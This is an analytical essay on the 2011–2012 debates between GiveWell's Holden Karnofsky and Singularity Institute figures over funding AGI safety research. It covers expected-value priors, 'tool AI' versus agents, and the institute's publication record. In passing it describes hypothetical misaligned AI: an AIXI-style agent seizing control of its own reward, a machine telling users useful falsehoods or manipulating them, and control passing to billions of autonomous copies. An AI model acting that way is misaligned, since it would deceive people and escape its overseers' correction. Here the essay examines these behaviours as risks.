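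He also quoted Moshe Looks, whom he described as Google's lead developer of AGI. At a conference in Oxford, Looks had told AI developers to listen to Yudkowsky, "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right". This remark is better evidence than a celebrity's support, as is the mention in Russell and Norvig's textbook, but a donor reported it, and it concerns Yudkowsky's ideas rather than the charity.

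The rest of Tallinn's case started from the size of the danger. He put the chance of "us dying from an AGI disaster" in double digits and compared the situation to having a terminal disease. Karnofsky thought that designing safety tools so early was a bit like designing Facebook before anyone used the internet. Tallinn accepted that the timing might not be ideal but thought doing nothing was much worse. He answered Karnofsky's request for commercial products by arguing that nobody demands that a cure for a fatal disease also be useful for something else.

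When Tallinn compared the work to defusing a bomb, Amodei objected that there might be no bomb, or one that looked very different from what anyone expected. The actions people associated with defusing it might even be the most likely to set it off. Karnofsky added that people who know nothing about bombs may not be able to help the bomb squad, and should perhaps work on something else. Tallinn replied that human intelligence had transformed the planet in 100,000 years, so a far greater intelligence would surely do so again. He thought this shifted the burden of proof to those who said the institute's activities couldn't be useful.

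It doesn't quite do that, because a patient with a terminal disease has more reason than anyone to ask whether a treatment has ever helped.

Tallinn thought tools were clearly more valuable than awareness, and mentioned "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut a machine down if it began to behave unexpectedly. He said the institute seemed to have enough money for what it was already doing, but he wanted it to think about how more could speed up the search for answers.

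That makes his praise less useful to a new donor than it first appears. If the institute's great achievement was to point out the problem, that work was already done, and another donation wouldn't fund it. A LessWrong reader made this point in the comments on *GiveWell interview with major SIAI donor Jaan Tallinn* (2011), estimating that identifying the problem accounted for 99 percent of the institute's value.

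### Where the two still differed

The emails were mostly about what the first AGI would be like. Karnofsky expected a program that reported its predictions and left people to act on them, an idea he developed in 2012 as "tool AI". He and Tallinn disagreed less about timing. Tallinn thought there was at least a 10 percent chance of AGI within two decades, and Karnofsky said this didn't sound unreasonable.

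On the last day, Tallinn tried to state Karnofsky's position. He understood Karnofsky to be at least 99 percent sure that the first AGI would only give advice, that it would have no harmful side effects, and that nobody would use it to build a more dangerous kind. Tallinn agreed that the institute's work would look nearly worthless to someone who believed all this. But he gave the scenario less than a 10 percent chance because it had "too many ANDs", and probably less than 1 percent once he counted other evidence.

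Karnofsky said that this wasn't exactly his view. He thought it most likely that narrower software would make the institute's work irrelevant before anyone built an AGI. A program that was superhuman only at philosophy, for example, could quickly redo everything the institute had done. He also saw a strong possibility that the whole framework was wrong and that their conversation would seem silly in 50 years. On the "ANDs", he replied that anyone can rephrase a prediction as a long list of things that must all come true. Tallinn saw Karnofsky's scenario as such a list, which was also how Karnofsky saw the institute's usefulness.

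Karnofsky concluded that he and Tallinn differed mainly over philosophy and how people would use AI, and hardly at all over computer science. Tallinn didn't think the source of their disagreement mattered much, since their different estimates for one scenario were enough to explain why they valued the institute differently.

### Giving early to a neglected field

Tallinn knew of between two and five research groups that took the safety of AGI seriously, depending on how he counted. Supporters thought this neglect made each donation more valuable, since the first few researchers in a field can take on its most obvious problems and the first donors may decide whether the field exists. In its appeal at the end of 2011, the institute claimed to have worked on the problem longer than anyone and noted that recent books on machine ethics dealt only with limited kinds of AI.

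Simple arithmetic shows why this appealed to people. With seven billion people alive, a 10 percent chance that everyone dies means 700 million expected deaths. If ten years of the institute's work, at $500,000 a year, reduced that chance by one part in 100,000, it would save 7,000 lives on average for $5 million, or about $700 each. Jonah S., presumably Sinick again, said at the time that GiveWell expected its international health charities to save a life for under $1,000. On these figures the institute does slightly better, even without counting future generations.

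But nobody had measured the figure of one part in 100,000. If the true figure was one part in 100 million, each life saved would cost about $700,000. If Amodei's worry about the bomb was justified, the work could cause deaths.

Yudkowsky thought that the small budgets were the problem. He wrote that any sensible plan for the world's philanthropy would spend $10 million a year on Friendly AI, about twenty times what the institute was spending. He asked readers to imagine the global financial sector running on $600,000 a year, and said they would probably think it wasn't worth expanding. One reader replied that able people were scarcer than money, and that a group of them could probably find a rich backer. Tallinn's remark that the institute had enough money partly supports this reply, at least for 2011.

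Other donors had more ordinary reasons. Brandon Reinhart gave because the institute's accounts were sound, and others gave because they trusted someone they had met. Tallinn explained in 2018 that he checks arguments as a programmer checks code, and assigns them some probability if he can't find a bug. He had also lent his reputation to ideas that people wouldn't otherwise take seriously. Karnofsky, too, had seen few decisive rebuttals of the institute's arguments, but he told the staff in a 2011 interview that this could be because the people best placed to rebut the arguments were ignoring them.

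### When any chance is enough

Some supporters thought they didn't need an estimate like one part in 100,000, because with the human race at stake "any imaginable probability of success" would be enough. Karnofsky had already dismissed this argument as Pascal's mugging, and in August 2011 he explained why in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)*.

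An estimate is unbiased if it is as likely to be too high as too low. Even when estimates are unbiased, a donor who compares many charities and picks the one with the highest estimate will tend to pick one whose estimate is too high. Coverage Critic's *The optimizer's curse wrong-way reductions* (2019) traces the first formal account of this effect, the "optimizer's curse", to a 2006 paper by Smith and Winkler.

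Karnofsky's remedy was to combine each estimate with a prior, meaning what you expected before you saw the estimate. His example was BeerAdvocate, a beer-ranking site that treats every beer as if it already had ten reviews at the site's average score of 3.66. A beer with three five-star reviews therefore gets only about 3.97, while a beer with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 gets about 4.70.

Charities don't come with a number of reviews, so Karnofsky used the likely size of the error in the estimate instead. Amodei worked out the mathematics for a prior and an error that both follow a bell curve. If the prior is centred on zero, the result is:

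adjusted value = estimate × prior variance ÷ (prior variance + error variance)

The variance is the square of the standard deviation, which measures how widely the values spread. Suppose the good done by your actions has a standard deviation of 1, in any unit.

Someone now tells you that a donation is worth 1,000, but the error in that estimate also has a standard deviation of 1,000. The adjusted value is 1,000 × 1 ÷ (1 + 1,000,000), or about 0.001. A second donation has an estimated value of only 10, but the error has a standard deviation of 3. Its adjusted value is 10 × 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 1, which is about a thousand times that of the first donation.

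This adjustment also deals with Pascal's mugging, as long as the error grows with the promise. A donor who tries to be cautious by assuming a 99.99 percent chance that the first estimate is worthless would still value the donation at 0.1, a hundred times what the formula gives. If the mugger promises a million instead, the donor's value rises to 100, while the formula's result falls to about a millionth.

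Karnofsky trusted his intuitions more than the formula, and said he would probably keep his objections even if the mathematics turned out to be flawed. One objection was that if donors simply followed the highest estimate, a charity would do best to announce a hugely valuable goal and disclose as little as possible about its progress.

### Objections to the prior

The formula depends on what the donor believes beforehand, and Karnofsky acknowledged that he couldn't say what the right prior for charities was. It might come from similar charities, from all charities or from everything people do to help others. David Barry, a commenter, showed how much the choice could matter. He started with an estimate that one kind of health charity saved a life for $100, and assumed that this was among the most cost-effective of its kind. If the middle 95 percent of such charities differed in cost per life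 saved by a factor of 10,000, he would expect a typical one to spend about $4,500 per life. If they differed by a factor of 10, he would expect about $260. Barry later realized that he had not adjusted the $100 estimate itself, but the choice of range would still matter.

The bell curve was a bigger problem. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the charity Giving What We Can, agreed that donors should adjust their estimates but said that the bell curve and the related log-normal curve were wrong for Pascal's mugging. Even for health programmes, he thought the log-normal curve was only a useful approximation, because some programmes do harm and others save so much money that they cost nothing overall.

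Carl Shulman used smallpox to argue that Karnofsky's examples left too little room for huge successes. He also pointed out that a simple description of the universe may allow enormous payoffs as easily as small ones, so someone who favours simple descriptions can't assume that a payoff's probability falls as fast as its size grows.

This objection matters when the evidence is good, because Karnofsky's formula then discounts it far too heavily. Suppose that one action in a million is worth 1,000 and all the others are worth nothing. The standard deviation is still about 1 and the average is still close to zero. Under this prior, an estimate of 1,000 with an error of 1,000 comes out at about 0.0016, so his formula is reasonable in treating wild guesses as nearly worthless. But if better research reduces the error to 100, this prior gives almost the full 1,000, while Karnofsky's formula gives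 0.1.

Yudkowsky had noticed something similar in Karnofsky's charts, some of which combined a prior centred on zero with a fairly precise estimate of 10. He commented on the LessWrong copy of GiveWell's post that the two couldn't both be right, and that anyone who found them so far apart should admit confusion instead of averaging them. Another reader took the charts to be exaggerated illustrations, which seems fair, but a donor who applied the formula to real cases could still average figures that conflict this badly.

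Coverage Critic goes further and argues that it is a mistake to try to understand all uncertainty through precise probabilities. Karnofsky partly shared this view, since he preferred to state an intuition openly rather than hide it in a formula.

Karnofsky replied to Shulman that he hadn't endorsed any particular distribution. In March 2013, a critique titled *Bayesian adjustment does not defeat existential risk charity* appeared on LessWrong, and Karnofsky responded that he agreed with the title and always had. In his view, the possibility of a vast benefit neither rules a charity out nor makes it a good one.

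### What was left of the case

The institute's leaders didn't want to defend the argument from tiny chances. The staff had disowned that argument in the February interview. Karnofsky recalled that Michael Vassar responded to the August post by saying Karnofsky was attacking a straw man.

Yudkowsky said that he had told others at the institute "over and over" to stop talking about small probabilities of large impacts. This suggests that some of them did use the argument, despite what the staff told Karnofsky. Yudkowsky disliked it because it shuts down debate. He thought that when a speaker tries to end a discussion that way, listeners can reasonably suspect that more discussion would hurt the speaker's case.

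Yudkowsky argued that smarter-than-human AI would very probably have an enormous effect and that people could do something about it. A reader asked what this meant for someone who accepted the danger but thought the institute had little chance of success. Yudkowsky suggested looking for a group with a better chance, perhaps the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. If none seemed to have even a medium chance, he advised choosing the most competent people working on the problem and gambling on them.

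This is reasonable advice, but it makes the institute's competence central to the decision, as Karnofsky had wanted. Another reader complained that Yudkowsky had never given a probability for the institute's success, although the reader had asked him for one by email and in public. A third doubted the institute's value because, as far as he could tell, nobody had a workable research programme for Friendly AI.

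In January 2012, Jonah S. wrote on GiveWell's blog that advanced technologies were at least a thousand times more likely to cause human extinction than well-understood risks were. But he thought the value of current efforts to prevent this was so uncertain that building a community of careful donors was probably a better investment, because its members could change direction as they learned more.

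## Were the institute's arguments sound?

Yudkowsky's advice to gamble on the most competent people would appeal only to a donor who already accepted the institute's account of the problem. In the first half of *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky explained why he didn't accept it. He had talked at length with supporters, and with non-supporters he believed understood the subject, and by May 2012 he no longer thought his doubts were a layman's misunderstandings.

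Holden Karnofsky objected that a machine the institute believed to be Friendly would probably still cause a disaster, that the institute had ignored a safer kind of software, and that its picture of the future depended on too many assumptions. He didn't claim to have refuted the institute's arguments, because he found them too vague to refute. Yudkowsky (2012) answered the objection about software that June in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, with help from Luke Muehlhauser and Carl Shulman. Muehlhauser (2012) addressed the rest a month later in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*.

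### A bet without a test

Karnofsky asked readers to suppose that the institute had built a machine vastly more intelligent than people and written what it considered an airtight argument that the machine's utility function was Friendly. A hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people would check the argument, and the institute would then switch the machine on. He estimated a more than 90 percent chance that the outcome would be as bad as if the machine were unfriendly.

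He admitted that he had no tight argument for this figure. His intuition was that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way. He quoted Wei Dai, who had pointed out that even after decades of practice, cryptographers often prove a scheme secure and later find a mistake in the proof or in its definition of security. Dai thought proving an AI Friendly would be harder.

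Karnofsky thought even this understated the danger. Programmers might fail to encode their values correctly, or they might encode them correctly and find that the values were catastrophic in a way nobody had foreseen. Even if the values were fine, the machine's model of the world might contain an error that nobody noticed until the machine had changed a great deal. By the institute's own reasoning, a small mistake in any of these would probably be fatal.

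Muehlhauser was glad that Karnofsky found Friendly AI so hard, and suggested further reasons for thinking so. The machine's values might change for the worse as it revised its basic concepts. The people able to build it might prefer a machine that made them rulers of the universe. The idea might even be incoherent, because there is not yet any proof that a machine can stably pursue a set of preferences about the world, whereas the human brain proves that general intelligence is possible. He still thought that not trying was worse, because an unfriendly AI would then be almost certain.

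The right comparison is between the risk of disaster with a theory of Friendliness and the risk without one. Suppose that disaster follows in 99 cases out of 100 if nobody works out such a theory, and in 90 out of 100 if somebody does. The theory then prevents disaster in 9 cases out of 100, which would be an enormous achievement, even though the machine is still about as dangerous as Karnofsky said. His figure counts against the institute only if people have a safer option.

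Muehlhauser therefore thought that this objection depended on the one about software. Karnofsky denied this in the comments, arguing that even if his own proposal turned out to be no safer, there might be other approaches that the institute hadn't thought of, or that nobody could develop until AI had advanced further. He believed that plenty of people already thought AGI might be dangerous, and that the institute went further by promoting one particular remedy, which he considered highly dangerous. Muehlhauser replied that they were talking past each other, because the institute was still considering several remedies.

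Karnofsky's point is a good reason not to launch an untested machine, but a weaker reason to stop studying how such a machine might go wrong, because researchers can only work on approaches that someone has already thought of.

Yudkowsky disputed the 90 percent figure. He suspected Karnofsky of imagining programmers who prove something irrelevant, such as that the processor does its arithmetic correctly, and then feel safe. In that case, he said, 90 percent was too low. Yudkowsky wanted a proof that the machine's goals would survive when it rewrote its own code. He thought such a proof would only make success possible, and that most of the safety would have to come from choosing the right goals to prove things about.

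Yudkowsky asked how Karnofsky, if he had allowed for all that, could tell in advance that a hundred careful experts would miss something. Human values are complicated, but not infinitely so. Yudkowsky said he would be "pretty relaxed about the outcome" given two hundred years to work on the problem and no penalty for guessing wrong.

This is a big concession, because Karnofsky was worried about the penalty for guessing wrong. A finite problem can still be too hard for people who get only one attempt. A commenter mentioned that somebody had recently hacked Google Chrome by chaining 14 bugs together, and a working AGI would probably be at least as complex as a web browser. Nobody in the exchange had a method for turning such examples into a probability, so the 90 percent figure deserves less weight than the reason Karnofsky gave for it.

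### Tools and agents

Karnofsky proposed "tool AI" as a safer option, an idea he and Tallinn had argued about in 2011. His example was Google Maps, which scores several routes on things like distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The driver can follow the route, ignore it or change the settings. The program has no overall goal of its own, so tricking the driver would serve no purpose.

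He set out the difference between a tool and an agent as two short lists of instructions, in which P is the quantity the user wants to maximize and D is the data the program already has.

| | Tool | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Calculate which action, A, would maximize P, based on D | Calculate which action, A, would maximize P, based on D |
| Step 2 | Display the result clearly: what A is, what it would probably lead to, and which other actions also score well | Carry out A |

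Both lists begin with the same step, finding an answer, so a programmer who can separate that step from the next can always choose to display the answer instead of acting on it. IBM's Watson spoke its answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could as easily have displayed its best candidates with their scores. Karnofsky suspected, without being very confident, that all intelligence works by listing options and scoring them before acting. Practically all existing software could run as a tool, and he thought people should expect the same of AGI.

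He didn't rule out agents forever. A tool AGI could help people work out a theory of Friendliness, probably so well that it would make all earlier work on the subject pointless. People could also use it to test a utility function safely before putting it into an agent.

The institute's circle had already discussed "oracle AI", a machine that only answers questions. Karnofsky thought people in these discussions usually pictured an agent with its own goals, kept in a box, that they hoped to control by force. Others pictured a machine whose goal was to answer helpfully, and he thought this goal would be about as hard to specify as Friendliness. His tool needed neither a box nor a carefully chosen goal.

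Supporters had already given him three replies in conversation. One was that AGI would come from a program rewriting its own code, and that such a program would inevitably be an agent. He answered that a tool could improve itself for a fixed number of rounds and then stop, leaving a better tool. Another was that a tool would have to collect data, which could be dangerous. He answered that it could work with the data it had and display a request for more.

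The remaining reply was that somebody would build an agent anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. Karnofsky answered that anyone so reckless would also ignore a theory of Friendliness, since using it would slow them down. He thought security measures that stopped people from launching unsafe agents would make more sense.

Karnofsky was probably right about reckless builders. But his answer accepts that tools alone won't keep the world safe. Muehlhauser also stressed this, and acknowledged that Karnofsky had never claimed otherwise. Even if six careful teams built only tools, a seventh could build an agent and destroy the world. Gwern later argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools would struggle to compete with agents, and also noted that people could misuse even a safe tool.

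Karnofsky was bothered most that the institute seemed to assume, without arguing for it, that AGI would be an agent. Supporters had referred him to two papers. A recent one by Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon briefly mentions question-answering machines but otherwise takes agents for granted. The other, a 2008 paper by Stephen Omohundro, defines an AI as a system that has goals and acts in the world to achieve them, so it also assumes that an AI would be an agent.

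The closest thing to an argument that Karnofsky could find was in Yudkowsky's essay "Dreams of Friendliness", which argues that even a machine that only answers questions needs goals to decide how to think, because it has to choose what to learn and pick one answer from all the possible ones. Karnofsky found this vague, and objected that Google Maps also picks one route from many while working as a tool.

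### Whether the institute should have answered sooner

To show how few people shared Karnofsky's solution, tool AI, Yudkowsky pointed out that John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and I. J. Good hadn't proposed it. Russell and Norvig's textbook discusses Friendly AI and the risks of AI for three and a half pages without mentioning it. Kurzweil wanted to merge people with machines, and the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber wanted machines that valued a certain kind of complexity in what they perceived. Yudkowsky begged for some compassion about the proposals the institute hadn't got to yet.

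Yudkowsky also denied that most software gives advice. Computers reallocate memory and cars change their fuel mix without waiting for a person's approval. Factory robots and high-frequency trading programs also act on their own. He thought people overlook these programs because they only notice software they interact with directly. In his view, programmers usually leave people out of decisions when consulting them would take too much time or money, or add too little.

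These examples are a good answer to the claim that AGI will be a tool by default. They are less effective against Karnofsky's wider case, because such programs do narrow jobs that engineers can test thoroughly. He had suggested much the same path for AGI, in which people would let a machine skip human review of particular steps only after those steps had proved reliable.

The list of thinkers shows that the institute was no more negligent than anyone else. But most of the people on it weren't asking the public for money to work on Friendly AI, and a charity that assumes AGI will be an agent should be able to explain why. One commenter named two researchers, Andrew Ng and Jeff Hawkins, who did think tool AI was the most likely approach.

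### Plans that nobody can check

Yudkowsky's more important argument was that "tool AI" sounds simple only when described in English. Karnofsky had sketched such a program for Tallinn in a few lines of code. It turns the user's request into a utility function, predicts the result of every possible action, scores each result and reports the action with the highest score.

No program can try every possible action. Yudkowsky pointed out that even Google Maps doesn't check every route, and that a program using shortcuts finds good answers rather than perfect ones. Its plans therefore depend on both what the user asked for and which plans it can easily find.

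His example of a hard search was the Rubik's Cube. Anyone can count the moves in a given solution, but it took researchers 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and 15 more to write a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. A machine that could beat people at such problems would have to do original research and write its own code, and Karnofsky's sketch had left all this out.

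Yudkowsky thought the sketch's final command, to report the best action, was also far from trivial. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, might recommend moving a pawn. If the player asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible move sequences. Or a machine might recommend a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, when no human can verify that the protein will fold as the machine predicts. After a dozen answers they had to take on faith, people would start asking for plans they could understand.

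Yudkowsky thought this would cause new problems, and adapted an example from a LessWrong commenter, Viliam_Bur. In it, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease. The machine reports that he can't and that he will certainly die soon. He kills himself in despair, so the disease is gone, the cure cost nothing and the prediction was correct. If the programmers rewarded good results instead of accurate predictions, the machine might tell people useful falsehoods.

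The example works only if the machine chooses its report based on what will happen after someone reads it. Karnofsky's tool was supposed to choose an action and then display it by a fixed procedure. But a fixed procedure might print a plan that no one can understand, and a procedure that adapts its explanation to the reader has to predict the reader's reactions, which brings back the risk of manipulation. People could avoid both problems by using only plans they can check themselves, but they would then give up much of what made a superhuman machine attractive.

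### An argument about an equation

Karnofsky tried to make his proposal more precise in the comments. Yudkowsky had mentioned AIXI, computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent. Yudkowsky said that someone with the right training could see from the equations that this agent would seize control of its own reward, and that Hutter had come to agree after talking to people at the institute.

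Karnofsky suggested turning AIXI into a tool. A program would use Hutter's equation to compute the best policy, print it in readable form and answer questions about its effects, but could not carry the policy out. People would study the policy, adjust the program until the policy looked safe, and then carry it out by other means. They would automate more of the process only after many good results. He thought this would be safer than trying to complete a theory of Friendliness before anyone had a working AGI.

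Yudkowsky replied that the equation couldn't even express what Karnofsky wanted. AIXI predicts the signals its sensors will receive, and its equation can only score those signals. Nobody knew how to give it a goal in the outside world, even in a very simple simulated universe. Its internal model might also take any form, so no simple procedure could translate it into terms people could understand.

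He then turned to the effects of a machine's plans. Suppose a machine offers a plan to free up a lot of computer storage by erasing everyone's music. A complete list of the plan's consequences would be too long to read. A short list is useful only if the machine can identify all the consequences people would want to hear about, such as the loss of their music.

Yudkowsky's best argument against tool AI doesn't depend on the machine deceiving anyone. Even an honest report from the machine has to leave out nearly everything, so whoever designs the report has to work out what matters to people. That was a large part of the Friendly AI problem, which Karnofsky hoped to put off.

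Karnofsky answered that ordinary programmers deal with smaller versions of these difficulties all the time. Google Maps doesn't think as he does, and a printout of its calculations would mean nothing to him, yet its map shows him clearly what will happen if he follows the directions. He asked why the same shouldn't be possible with AGI.

Yudkowsky thought Google Maps was far too simple an example to settle the matter. The winning program in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict which films people would like, blended 107 different algorithms, and finding out why it recommended a film would be much harder than explaining a route from Google Maps. He complained that everyone had a favourite comparison. Hanson compared the arrival of AI to the industrial revolution, and Kurzweil compared it to Moore's law. Yudkowsky wanted to discuss how a particular design would work instead.

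He also admitted that his own plans relied on keeping parts of an AI understandable to its programmers. He expected this to be perhaps 30 percent of the total difficulty, and thought his plans might fail there. So the two men agreed that people needed to see what a machine was doing, but disagreed about how hard this would be.

Karnofsky suspected that the Netflix team had good ways of seeing why their program produced its results. He asked the institute for examples of existing software that people had to prove safe before running. A commenter suggested cryptographic libraries and the space shuttle's navigation code.

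Another commenter added that cryptographic schemes can fail even after a hundred researchers have checked the proof. The proof may treat numbers as exact when a computer only approximates them, or it may ignore how long the computer takes, which an attacker can use to work out a secret key. Cryptography therefore gives some support to both men. Cryptographers do try to prove things in advance, as Yudkowsky wanted, but their proofs often fail to guarantee security, as Karnofsky feared.

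### Who could judge a tool

*Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* finally argued that deciding whether to build a tool at all would take special skills. Whoever decided would have to know how much safer a machine becomes if it can't rewrite itself, and how much safer if a human must approve every plan. Yudkowsky conceded that he had made little progress on stating precisely what human approval achieves.

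Yudkowsky said he would hire nearly the same team for a tool AI as for an agent, with somewhat less emphasis on the mathematics of self-reference. He compared the opposite view to thinking that an expert who had increased a company's sales of oranges couldn't do the same for bananas. He also reminded Karnofsky that many people see no need for an institute that rates charities, because they don't know what they miss by giving on instinct.

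This is a good argument for having such specialists, but it doesn't show that the institute employed them. Yudkowsky separated the two claims himself. He could understand someone who didn't know whether the institute was doing the job well, but not someone who was sure that nobody needed to do it.

Ordinary readers also found the argument hard to judge. One compared himself to an independent voter watching a political debate, whose opinion shifted with every point that sounded sensible. Another said Yudkowsky was arguing that only technical knowledge could settle the issue, so readers without it had to go by presentation and style.

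### Too many assumptions

Karnofsky also objected that the institute's scenario depended on more assumptions than it seemed to. Specialized programs already beat people in a growing number of fields, and he had told Tallinn that such programs would probably make the institute's work irrelevant before anyone built an AGI. He thought a theory of Friendliness mattered only if AGI arrived in a sudden jump, and he had seen no public argument that it would.

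Even a sudden jump might not make the theory relevant. As far as Karnofsky knew, Watson's developers could measure its intelligence only by checking whether it gave the answers a well-informed person would give. Programmers often call a program intelligent when it does what they want, so making a program more intelligent might also make it Friendly. This seems plausible as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one, but it is much less reassuring when they can't, as with the cancer protein.

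He thought there was an over 90 percent chance that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would come to seem nonsensical, irrelevant or unimportant. This is separate from his other 90 percent estimate, which was about what would happen if the institute launched a machine. He concluded that the institute's work would most likely have no effect on the risk of extinction, and that any effect it did have would increase the risk.

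Karnofsky didn't list the assumptions with a probability for each, but a list might look like this:

1. People build an AGI soon enough for present work to matter.
2. It arrives in a sudden jump, before specialized software has transformed the world.
3. It is an agent with a utility function.
4. People can't stop it.
5. Ordinary engineering doesn't give it good goals.
6. A theory from decades earlier still applies to it.

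If each of the six steps has a 70 percent chance, multiplying the chances gives about 12 percent for all six. At 68 percent each, the result falls just below 10 percent. Someone could therefore find every step fairly likely and still end up close to Karnofsky's view.

Such multiplication can also mislead, because the steps may depend on one another. For example, if AGI arrives in a sudden jump, people will have less time to stop it. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that the institute is broadly right about AI, in which case each step has a 90 percent chance of being true. If it is broadly wrong, each step has a 40 percent chance. Each step still has a 70 percent chance overall, but the chance that all six are true is now about 32 percent, because they tend to be true or false together.

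The calculation also covers only one route to the outcome. If three independent routes each had a 12 percent chance of leading there, the chance that at least one would do so is about 32 percent.

Muehlhauser's main defence was that the case for working on AI risk didn't depend on a sudden jump, though he admitted that the institute's name and much of Yudkowsky's writing gave that impression. He reduced the case to four claims: machines will eventually do most tasks, they won't necessarily do things we like, people can improve the odds, and people should start now. He also argued that control might pass quickly from people to machines even without a machine that improves itself. If the hardware was ready long before the software, there could be one autonomous AI one day and ten billion copies soon after.

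Removing the sudden jump from the list above raises the result only from 12 percent to 17 percent. Muehlhauser's version gains more from being vaguer about what the machines will be like and what people should do about them, but that vagueness also gives donors less reason to fund a theory of Friendliness in particular.

He tried to close this gap by saying that a Friendly AI team wouldn't commit itself to one theory, because part of its job was to work out which research was likely to become obsolete as the field developed. A sensible research group would work this way. The team could then stay useful if Karnofsky was right about the future, but any particular theory it had already produced might still become obsolete.

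Muehlhauser's four claims came from the outline of a paper that he, Shulman, Paul Christiano and Nick Beckstead hadn't had the resources to write. Muehlhauser said the point about ten billion copies was one of many that the institute hadn't yet written up in detail. Karnofsky could hardly have answered these arguments, since they hadn't been published.

### Concessions

Before the debate began, Muehlhauser had already conceded to Karnofsky that some of the objections, including the one about tool AI, still lacked an answer in clear writing, though he said they were wrong. Yudkowsky allowed that a machine that couldn't modify itself might turn out to be the best solution, though he thought it unlikely that anyone could make one smarter than people. He also said that he hadn't answered some of Karnofsky's points that deserved a reply.

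Karnofsky granted that a broader mission would weaken some of his criticisms. He also called tools dangerous in their own right, though much less so than agents.

Karnofsky made a larger concession in the original post, where he said he would have found the institute's case strong enough to invest in if the only objections had been some better-known ones. These were that AGI might be a long way off, might be less powerful than the institute expected, or might prefer to bargain with people rather than attack them. He pointed out that humans are far more intelligent than mosquitoes and would like to be rid of them in many places, but still haven't managed it.

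The replies also affected some readers' opinions of the institute. In the comments on *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, one donor gave $3,000, saying that Muehlhauser had made a strong case, and another gave $1,100. A third reader said that one particularly bad argument in Yudkowsky's reply had lowered his opinion of the institute.

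## Did it produce research, and were its staff qualified?

Critics thought that the Singularity Institute had published very little, that its staff spent most of their time on essays and events, and that they weren't qualified to do the research. In May 2012 Karnofsky wrote that the number of publications per person "seems low". He also saw no qualifications or achievements to suggest that the staff were suited to understanding AI or organizing the construction of a Friendly one.

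Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, had never attended college. Horgan noticed "the arrogance of the autodidact" in Yudkowsky's writing, but thought it was part of his charm and called him a stubbornly original theorist.

### Flare

The institute launched a programming language called Flare in July 2001 and cancelled it in 2003. According to KurzweilAI's *XML-based 'Flare' programming language project launched* (2001), a programmer called Dmitriy Myshkin headed the work. The Flare Project website lists four other people, with Yudkowsky responsible for specifications and architecture. Flare would store programs as XML, a standard format for labelled text, so that one Flare program could easily read and change another. Yudkowsky said this would let an AI "introspect and tinker with" its own source code.

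The foreword to the Singularity Institute's *Goals of Flare* (2001), titled "Earth needs Flare", promises concepts that no programming language had ever had and the ability to solve problems that nobody could realistically solve in any other. But the design on the project's website was still only "proposed".

In 2011 the staff told Karnofsky that Flare could have been impressive. He replied that he completely understood dropping a project after a change of mind, but that as an outsider he was waiting for actual achievements. That seems fair. Yudkowsky may well have been right to stop, but an unfinished language isn't evidence that its designers could have finished it.

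### What the institute published

MIRI still keeps a list of its publications, which has 53 items from 2001 to 2013. The table sorts them by where they appeared at the time and omits years without publications. The "self-published" column includes working papers, technical reports, drafts and preprints.

| Year | Journal articles | Book chapters | Conference papers | Self-published | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
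| 2001 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2004 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2007 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2008 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2009 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 2010 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 2011 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2012 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| 2013 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 18 | 22 |

The first journal article on this list appeared more than eleven years after the institute was founded. Nine of the fourteen conference papers were for meetings on computing and philosophy in 2009 and 2010, and four were for the AGI conferences that Ben Goertzel founded. The first paper on the list from AAAI, one of the main general conferences on AI, is a workshop paper from 2014.

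In the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter*, Muehlhauser wrote that the institute had published "30+ research papers" and so had certainly not neglected research. The list has 31 items up to that point, so his number is about right, but 11 of them are working papers or preprints.

The institute paid salaries to three people in both 2008 and 2009, and the list has seven items for those two years, or slightly more than one per employee per year. That is respectable for a small charity whose employees also had to run a conference, but it overstates what the paid staff produced, because other people did much of the writing. Carl Shulman is credited on eight of the fifteen items from 2009 and 2010. The institute didn't hire him as a researcher until 2011, and according to Muehlhauser, he wrote papers for it as a volunteer before then. Karnofsky's complaint about output per person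 was therefore stronger than the totals suggest.

### The comparison with Oxford

In *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010* (September 2011), Kaj Sotala tried to work out whether the Singularity Institute or Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute would make better use of his donations. He took the Oxford figures from that institute's own achievements report, and the Singularity Institute's figures mostly from its website and blog.

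| | Future of Humanity Institute | Singularity Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Academic writing | 22 highlighted journal articles, 34 book chapters and 3 editions of books | 15 items on its publications page |
| Citations | 59 to the journal articles | 1 |
| Talks | 95 | Not counted, but far fewer |
| Media appearances | About 100 | Not counted, but far fewer |
| Income | About $711,000 from October 2008 to September 2009 | $426,000 in 2008 and $628,000 in 2009 |

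Oxford's income was about a third higher than the Singularity Institute's average for those two years, but it produced nearly four times as many articles and chapters. Its staff was small, and for half of the period its only researchers were Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg, although unpaid associates also contributed.

The citations are weaker evidence. One paper on cognitive enhancement had 39 of Oxford's 59 citations, and a draft of it had been online since 2006. The other 21 articles had 20 citations in total, which is still more than the Singularity Institute had. Sotala warned that people had had little time to cite recent papers and that Google Scholar counts some pages it shouldn't. He also didn't list the Singularity Institute's fifteen items, so it isn't clear whether they include Yudkowsky's two chapters in *Global Catastrophic Risks*.

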